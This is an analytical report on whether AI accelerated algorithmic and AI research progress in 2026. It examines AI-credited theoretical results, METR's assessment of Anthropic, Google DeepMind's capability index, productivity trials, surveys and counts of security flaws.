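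In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the α. According to a post by Aaronson that month, they credited the main ideas entirely to the model GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

Their result also implies that an older deterministic algorithm runs in linear time. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published that algorithm in 2002 and proved that it was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't say how fast that was.

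### How many records to count

These results were part of a much larger release by OpenAI on 6 October. It contained 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, puts 40 of the groups under theoretical computer science. These include the 9/4 exponent and faster ways to multiply whole numbers and compute Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies.

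Between September and November, AI helped improve algorithms for at least six standard textbook problems: matrix multiplication, whole-number multiplication, Fourier transforms, shortest paths, 3-SAT and minimum spanning trees. The algorithm families Sherry and Thompson studied averaged about half an improvement in total every three months, so the pace was about 12 times as fast. If improvements arrived independently at the old rate, the chance of six or more in three months would be about 1 in 60,000.

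But they didn't arrive independently, since three of the six appeared in OpenAI's release of 6 October. The six were also selected after the fact. A proper comparison would check which of all 113 families improved in 2026. It would very probably still show an acceleration, because the recent human pace was below the long-run average, but the factor of 12 is only a rough estimate.

The unit of counting matters even more. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list dozens of problems that their one algorithm speeds up, from comparing tree-shaped data to packing a knapsack, so counting problems would turn one discovery into dozens of records. Counting papers, on the other hand, can understate a large advance. Twelve papers between 1976 and 2018 took small factors off the n³ steps for shortest paths, so the first reduction in the exponent would count as just the thirteenth record. The two refutations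 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis should count as one record, although a lucky accident is less likely because rival laboratories found them at about the same time.

The choice of targets can also distort the pace. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups represent a success rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems are chosen and how they are attempted. A company that points its model at thousands of famous problems at once will produce a burst of famous results, even if the model is no better than people at any one of them, because human theorists spread their time over many less famous questions. The 3SUM result is an exception, because nobody had asked the model to work on it.

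Finally, a count does not measure the size of each gain. The table shows how much each new bound would save on a problem with a million items if constant factors did not matter.

| Problem | Old bound | New bound | Saving at a million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.1% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% |
| 3-SAT | about 1.31^n | e^(n/√log n) | none, since both are out of reach |
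| Minimum spanning tree | m × α | m | at most a factor of 4 |

The old bounds for 3SUM and shortest paths are from textbooks. The median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by 15% a year at this size, so the improvement in 3SUM equals about four weeks of progress at that rate. The lower exponent would not halve the work until lists reached about 10^376 numbers. Under Sherry and Thompson's method, the 3-SAT improvement would score zero because both the old and new running times are impossibly long.

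Neither measure captures the effect theorists found most important, which is that when an assumption proves false, every result that depended on it loses its support. But the problems in those results don't automatically become easier. Alman and Vassilevska Williams give the example of deciding whether three of n points lie on a straight line. The main evidence that this takes about n² steps was the assumption about 3SUM. That evidence is gone, but nobody has an algorithm with a lower exponent.

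### Lists drawn up in advance

A count of solved problems is more convincing if the problems were chosen before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. The Open Problems Project, one of the lists that METR examined, has 78 problems in computational geometry, many of which involve finding an algorithm or a running time. Researchers had resolved 17 of them by August 2026, 13 by 2010 and the others in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. METR found no case in which the researchers credited AI.

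After 2010, only about one problem dropped off the list every four years. Even if AI had made that pace five times as fast from January 2026, the chance of no solution by mid-August would still have been about 45%, so the lack of AI solutions was very weak evidence against a speedup.

At least two results since then relate to problems on the list, but neither clearly solves one. One problem is to find faster algorithms for all the problems that are at least as hard as 3SUM. There is now a faster algorithm for 3SUM itself, but not for testing whether any three points in a set lie on a line. Another is to find how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. OpenAI's release includes a proof that five are not enough, which leaves six or seven. Updating METR's count would require comparing all 78 problems with the 372 groups.

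A list whose problems are solved more often is more informative. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, though in mathematics rather than algorithms. Of its 101 scored entries, 13 were resolved from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. METR then found three more results by August 2026. AI helped with two of them, and one settled only half of a problem. At the old pace, the chance of three or more results in that time would be about 11%.

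For running times, a better starting point would be a list like the one in Vassilevska Williams's column *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*, which predates the results of 2026. OpenAI's 4,000 problems could also serve, if the company fixed the list before running the model and published the failures as well as the successes. Researchers could then give the same unsolved problems to each new model. However, laboratories can target a public list once they know that people are using it to measure progress.

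### A better record of who did what

AI's contribution is easier to trace in complexity theory than in software, where programmers don't have to mention a language model's help. Each of the autumn's main theoretical results came with a statement of what the model did and what people did. Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, labels the paper's text as primarily AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by people.

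Proofs are also more likely than programs to have one central idea, and Lean can confirm that a proof is correct whoever wrote it. AI companies have a strong reason to advertise such results. However, author names are a poor guide to AI's contribution. The 3SUM paper has two human authors, although an AI model found the algorithm.

The companies' own statements leave a lot out. "No human input" describes a single session, and an Anthropic employee chose the cryptographic problem that led to 3SUM. Anthropic's statements also omit how many other sessions failed. OpenAI told reporters that most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but Leech and colleagues found that it had published the prompts for only ten.

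The number of attempts allows a rough estimate of cost. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computation for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 on each group of results.

### Why programs run no faster

Most of the improvements in Sherry and Thompson's survey would have helped real programs. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Algorithms with lower growth rates generally did not have larger constants, though fast matrix multiplication was a notable exception.

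The results of autumn 2026 mostly resemble the exception. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their constants "enormous". Their main theorem also requires each crowd in the example to have at least D^18 people. For a club of ten members, that is 10^18 people per crowd, and at that size the formula gives a saving of only 14% compared with N² steps.

The 3-SAT algorithm is even further from practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two versions uses its new method only when a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so on any problem that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm just tries every combination. Simpler versions may lower the threshold, but SAT solvers in everyday use already handle many large problems by exploiting structure that a worst-case bound doesn't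 reflect.

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's October release, but he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understood them. If that happens, the gains will appear in other record series, probably years later and credited to whoever turns the ideas into working programs.

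## Measurements inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The record series discussed so far are all public, but the companies that use AI most heavily in their own research keep many of their methods secret. Two measurements from inside such companies were published in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

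Both measurements track how capable the companies' models are, which depends on training compute as well as algorithmic efficiency, so better methods are only one possible reason for a steeper line.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the assessment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that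 person's work.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that can be graded. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous and that it worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models.

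### How the index turns scores into a rate

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An online note titled *Epoch AI* describes the AECI as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most internal to Anthropic. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit all the scores. In a simple version, the expected score is

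1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 2 points above it scores 88%, and one 4 points above it scores 98%. Near 100%, a large gain in capability adds little to the score, as in chess when one engine wins nearly every game. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are getting close to 100%, which makes the capability of the newest models the hardest to measure.

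METR's main estimate is that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The earlier pace was probably not slow by older standards, because the baseline period begins at about the time when Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the public index accelerated by 90%.

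Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses, particularly those with different assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty, give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Suppose the index rises by 10 points in one year, as models master the easier tests, and by 10 the next, as they master the harder ones. If the analyst places the harder tests twice as far apart, the second gain becomes 20 points and the pace of progress seems to have doubled. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores offer little basis for choosing the right spacing.

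The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Globaia reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic may have trailed the leading companies in 2025, which would make its baseline unusually slow and 1.4 closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make the older trend too steep and 1.4 too low.

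Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9 when METR added the latest unreleased internal models. The data from public models alone could be read as a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, with the same slope before and after. The internal models made a lasting change of slope more plausible. METR could date each one by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Outsiders who date models by their public release miss those that are never released and may date others months too late.

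### Why training compute is an unlikely cause

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that work like extra computation. On a logarithmic scale the two add up:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(compute multipliers)

Training compute has grown for years, but growth at a steady rate, such as tripling every year, only keeps the line straight. Compute would bend the line upwards only if it started growing faster. METR therefore had to compare how fast compute grew before and after October 2025, not just look at the amount in any one year.

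According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on its training compute in each domain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it is far less confident about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Someone with only public benchmark scores could not have compared progress with training compute, because AI companies seldom publish how much compute went into each model.

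With training compute excluded, better methods are the most likely explanation for the speed-up, but AI need not have found them. A company can also find better methods by hiring more researchers or giving them more computers for experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### The guess of 80 per cent

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not all of its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2), assuming that the contributions simply add up.

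METR reached the 80% figure by judgement rather than calculation. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, says the reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted.

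Some of the interviews are public. One researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, which made some experiments not worth doing, and that people test many more ideas with AI. AI could therefore speed up the search for better methods, but it is unclear by how much, since many of the extra experiments may not produce any improvement. Researchers also described "signs of life" of AI working more independently. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

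The comparison may understate AI's total effect. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, during the baseline period, so its engineers already had some help from AI agents before October.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and had the right to disclose where they depended on redacted material.

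Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be the closest counterpart to the public record series. Readers have a capability index instead, and have to trust METR that the undisclosed evidence supports the same conclusion. They also can't check METR's finding that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

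Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Anthropic also had money at stake. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

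These are good reasons to be cautious about the number, but weaker reasons to doubt that anything changed, because METR chose its own methods and saw several kinds of evidence besides the index. METR's public analysis alone would support a claim of some acceleration, but not a precise factor of two.

### Anthropic's own estimate

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated a smaller effect from AI. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the public version, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

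The private version was closer to METR's view. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also called a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

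METR's factor of two compares the present pace of progress with the past pace, while Anthropic's factor compares the present pace with what it would be without AI. On METR's central figures, the ratio of the present pace to the pace without AI is about 1.7, so Anthropic's public statement could be correct even if the pace has doubled.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the baseline pace. Cotra describes the baseline as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic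 acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

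### How much faster the methods would have to improve

If training compute did not grow faster, the whole acceleration had to come from better methods (compute multipliers). If compute and methods each supplied half of the old progress, methods have to supply three times as much as before for total progress to double, going from 0.5 to 1.5 while compute stays at 0.5. If methods supplied two-thirds of the old progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gets the same range, about 2.5 to 3.

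Labour has to rise even more, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. With the same experiment compute, a company would need nine times the labour to improve methods three times as fast. The table applies this reasoning to several of METR's estimates, assuming methods supplied half of the old progress.

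| Rate of capability progress, compared with before | Rate of progress in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 times | 23 times |

These requirements apply at the moment the pace changes. If improvements get harder to find, effort has to keep growing faster to hold the new pace, as in the research formula. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Staff gave a similar average, 12, in informal polls, though METR put little weight on those.

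The calculation works backwards from the result, so it can't confirm that the result is right, but it does show how sensitive the conclusion is to the estimate used. As the estimate rises from 1.1 to 2.9, the labour needed rises from 1.4 to 23 times the old amount. At the low end, ordinary hiring would be enough.

Productivity gains can also be estimated from the amount of code engineers write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the lines were as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. A doubling would be well below the 7.8 in the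 table, though Kwa's figure is a minimum and refers to a period several months earlier.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that, by the company's figures, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

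The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers review it. This is consistent with the figures above, because a person can direct and check a change without typing any of it. If AI makes the other 12% of DeepMind's changes alone, and each would have taken a person as long as any other change, it frees 12% of the programmers' time. They could then make about 1.14 times as many changes (1 / 0.88), plus whatever they gain from AI's help with the rest. Neither percentage measures the speed of research.

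In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. AI can contribute a large part of the work while the index rises at its old rate, so his statement need not be a reversal. In the earlier example of a research team that stopped hiring, AI did half the work and the line stayed straight because each doubling took more work than the last. Releases can also become more frequent without the index rising faster, since each one may bring a smaller improvement.

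The remark came a month after the report and included no measurement, so the report is better evidence about the pace up to October. The report is still a company's account of itself, without an outside examination like METR's at Anthropic. The two companies' indexes may contain different tests and respond differently as those tests saturate. It is also quite possible that both results are right, and that Anthropic gained more from AI than DeepMind did or had a slower baseline. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers lies between the two.

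### Why announced savings give no rate

Companies also announce specific improvements their AI systems have made. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split large matrix multiplications in one of Gemini's kernels, the small programs that do the basic calculations on a chip. The kernel became 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. This is algorithmic progress in the strict sense, and AI did part of the research.

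Making the kernel run 1.23 times as fast cut its running time by 19%. If that saved 1% of the total, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%.

To work out how much such a saving speeds up progress, we need to know how fast training was improving without AI. Suppose engineers normally halve the cost of training every year. A 1% saving is then worth about five days of ordinary progress, and AI would have to find about 69 such savings a year, on top of what people find, to double the pace. We can't tell from Google DeepMind's announcement of a success how many others there were that year, how many attempts failed, or how many of the improvements engineers would soon have made themselves.

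Larger numbers can be even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The models improved greatly at this task, but Anthropic's real training did not become 52 times as fast, because engineers had already removed much of the waste from it. When METR gave Opus 4.8 a NanoGPT program that people had spent two years improving, the gain was 1.5%.

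A better measure would be how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of the same quality, with the changes that AI found listed separately. Anthropic has at least the yearly estimate, since its estimates of algorithmic progress are among the figures that METR saw but could not publish.

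## What the cases share and how to tell whether AI is the cause

The table shows where each case stood in early December 2026. It includes one of METR's seven series, the Hutter Prize for compressing a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia text, which has had too little activity to discuss at length.

| Case | Held fixed | New data | Who reports | AI's documented share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
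| NanoGPT | Chips, text, target loss | Often several records a month | Contestants; organisers check | Five small records by August | Very large gains by October; AI's part unknown |
| CIFAR-10 | Chip, pictures, accuracy | About one record a year | Contestants; organisers check | The latest accepted record | Too few records to tell |
| Hutter Prize | Text, time, memory | No record from October 2023 to August 2026 | Organisers | None claimed | Too few records to tell |
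| Gurobi | Machine and problems, within each comparison | Yearly | The seller | None disclosed | Large gain in November, perhaps within the usual range |
| MIPLIB | Problems, but not computing power | 28 updates by August | Contributors; maintainers check | None stated | No acceleration by August |
| Stockfish | Opponent, playing time, hardware | Many versions a year | Independent tester | One 0.6% patch | No clear acceleration |
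| Matrix exponent | The mathematical problem | Every year or two | Researchers, AI companies | Nearly all of the 2026 drop | Huge jump; minimum reached |
| Other running times | Each problem's definition | About two records a year in 113 families, to 2019 | Researchers, AI companies | Main ideas of the big autumn results | Burst of records; lasting pace unknown |
| Anthropic's models | Benchmarks | With each new model | Anthropic; METR examined the data | 80% of the acceleration, by METR's guess | Pace roughly doubled |
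| Google DeepMind's models | Not published | Not published | Google DeepMind | No estimate | Steady to October |

None of the ten series holds effort fixed, so a steeper line in any of them could come from more people or more computers for experiments.

AI sped up algorithmic progress if progress would have been slower without it. Nobody can observe 2026 without AI, so an analyst has to use other evidence to estimate how fast progress would have been.

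### Credit lines and dates

The most direct evidence that AI caused an improvement is an explicit credit. For the matrix exponent, that is nearly enough, because an OpenAI model found the proofs and people had barely lowered the bound since 2010, so they were unlikely to have reached 9/4 that autumn on their own. Credit for a small gain is much weaker evidence. Hiverge's AI-attributed NanoGPT record cut the time by 1.2%, which equals three or four days of progress at the contest's pace over the following months. If a person would have found the same changes a week later, AI hardly affected the series of record times.

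In software, credit lines are often missing. METR found an AI credit on only 26 of the 1,927 security flaws that Microsoft disclosed between January and 11 August 2026, although Microsoft was disclosing flaws about 2.5 times as fast as in 2025. Credits can also be vague. METR counted 15 AI-marked flaws in cURL, but 14 of those entries only name a finder who works for an AI security company and give no method.

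Other accounts give AI too much credit. When Hiverge announced its CIFAR-10 record, it said that "domain expertise is no longer a prerequisite for breakthrough results". METR points out that people may use their expertise to choose the problem, train the model and check the answer, even if the prompt is generic.

If credits are unreliable, an analyst can check whether the pace changed when a new model came out, but models now appear so often that almost any change will be close to a release. If a notable model comes out every two months, no date is more than a month from a release. The dates in a series may also reflect when results were published rather than when they were found. OpenAI published 372 groups of results on a single day, and Anthropic's 3SUM algorithm existed for weeks before the paper appeared.

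The timing of a speedup is better evidence that AI caused it if AI's effect is also large enough to explain it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, checked this for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two, or three times the usual pace. Todd favoured an estimate that AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive. Because progress also needs computing power, that would make it only about 1.2 times as fast. Todd thought the likelier explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. METR's later data from inside Anthropic made a lasting change more plausible, but a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would still be too small to triple the pace.

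### Comparing one series with another

Comparing a series in which people use AI heavily with a similar one in which they hardly use it can help separate AI's effect from other changes. Suppose the first improved by 10% a year before 2026 and by 20% a year afterwards, while the second went from 8% to 14% a year. Something other than AI, perhaps cheaper computers for experiments, must have caused the second series to speed up by 6 percentage points. If it helped the first series equally, AI could account for the remaining 4 points of that series' 10-point speedup.

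This assumes that, without AI, both series would have sped up by the same number of points. They might have sped up by the same proportion. The untouched series grew 1.75 times as fast as before, so the other would have gone from 10% to 17.5% without AI, and AI would account for only 2.5 points. If people working on the "untouched" series quietly used AI too, 4 points understates AI's effect. And if each change has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2, so the whole effect could easily be chance.

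A series unaffected by AI is hard to find among the ten cases. Stockfish and Gurobi have the least documented AI use, but neither is known to be free of it. They are also poor comparisons for NanoGPT, because the series did not move together even before AI could do much. Progress on NanoGPT nearly stopped for seven months in 2025 while Stockfish kept gaining strength. METR also shows cost trends from a database of 66 technologies, but those end in 2013, so they can show how uneven progress was before AI but not what else changed in 2026.

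An analyst can also check whether progress sped up most where people used AI most. The cases partly fit this pattern. AI systems found the main ideas behind the autumn's theoretical results, where the change was greatest, while Stockfish has one small AI-attributed patch and no clear change. But companies will naturally choose to use AI on problems where it already does well. There is also reason not to read too much into the pattern, since AI writes much of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only one reports an acceleration.

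### A trial that people no longer wanted to join

A controlled trial avoids the problem of choice by randomly assigning who may use AI, or for which tasks. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) describes a second attempt, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

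The ten programmers who had also been in the earlier trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both groups include no change, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

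A trial can miss most of AI's effect if programmers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours and doesn't help with the rest, so the total falls from 200 hours to 110. If the programmer submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will show no effect.

Lower pay may have made this worse, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

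METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone gets the same tasks, and trials that assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. The last design would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join.

For algorithms, it might be easier to randomise the problems. A company with a list of 4,000 open problems could give its model a random half and, a year later, count how many problems in each half anyone had solved. No one would have to work without AI, though outsiders using AI on the other half would shrink the difference between the halves.

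### What researchers say about their own productivity

Surveys are much easier to run. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. The median reported change in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

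The two measures, speed and value, differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quicker. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two days. That is a large gain in speed, but if the display wasn't worth two days' work, the gain in value is small. METR considers value the better guide to how much AI speeds up research.

On one of the questions about value, the median respondent put AI's effect at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. We would expect a steady rise like this if AI were gradually speeding up research, but people judge such effects badly. In METR's first trial, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

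The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

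METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity, instead of asking researchers about themselves. It also wants companies to use larger samples. METR's May review had criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

### From eight times the code to research output

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor is a count, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Kwa uses a standard economic formula to convert it into research output:

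research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it and AI helps with nothing else, producing eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking or planning experiments. Kwa tried other assumptions and found that they made little difference.

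| How well code can replace other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately, as in the formula | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If researchers write eight times as much code, their research output rises by nearly the same amount whether code is a good or a poor replacement for other work. If it is a poor replacement, they soon have enough code and move on to other work. They would then write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good replacement, they spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount.

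The eightfold increase in lines of code is less certain than the formula, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, finished tasks had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when programmers could use AI. With β at one half, the gain falls below 2 if fewer than half of the lines represent real output. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, real output has risen only 4.4 times, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08.

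Researchers also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, and some write more of it because AI makes coding fun. If AI doubled the length of the code, and half of what remained after correcting for that was nearly worthless, the gain would be only 1.4 times. Kwa considers effects that large unlikely. The code count rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring, while the models' style didn't become much wordier. Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5 times.

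Even a correct estimate of how much AI raises researchers' output wouldn't equal the speedup in progress, which also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress grows with researchers' output to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. By this formula, a 2.83-fold gain in output speeds up progress 1.77 times, and the doubling that METR's respondents reported would speed it up about 1.5 times. Both speedups are well above 1 but less than a doubling, and even a doubling could easily go unnoticed in a yearly series of records.

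### Security flaws, where the bend is plain

Computer security is an example of a much larger change. The table uses METR's counts of newly disclosed flaws in cURL, the encryption library OpenSSL, the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 (42%) |
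| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 (46%), perhaps 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 (11%) |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 (1%) |

cURL's pace didn't settle down afterwards. Its lead developer, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, put the total for 2026 at 81 by November.

AI is very probably the main cause for cURL and OpenSSL. AI is credited with finding about half of their flaws, and the two projects with the highest share of AI credits had the largest rises. For Microsoft, the credits alone would explain almost none of the increase, so either most AI use there goes unlabelled or something else also contributed. METR suggests that fear of AI may also have led people to spend more on traditional searches.

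The exact size of the rise is uncertain because it depends heavily on whether flaws are counted by date of discovery or publication. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) reports the company AISLE's claim that its AI system found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL published on 27 January 2026, but found them in the autumn and winter of 2025. Counting those twelve in the year they were found changes OpenSSL's counts from 6 and 39 to 18 and 27, and the rise in pace from 11 times to about 2.5 times. This correction is incomplete because other flaws also waited for publication. AISLE had also found three of the flaws that OpenSSL published in 2025, so the baseline already included flaws found by AI.

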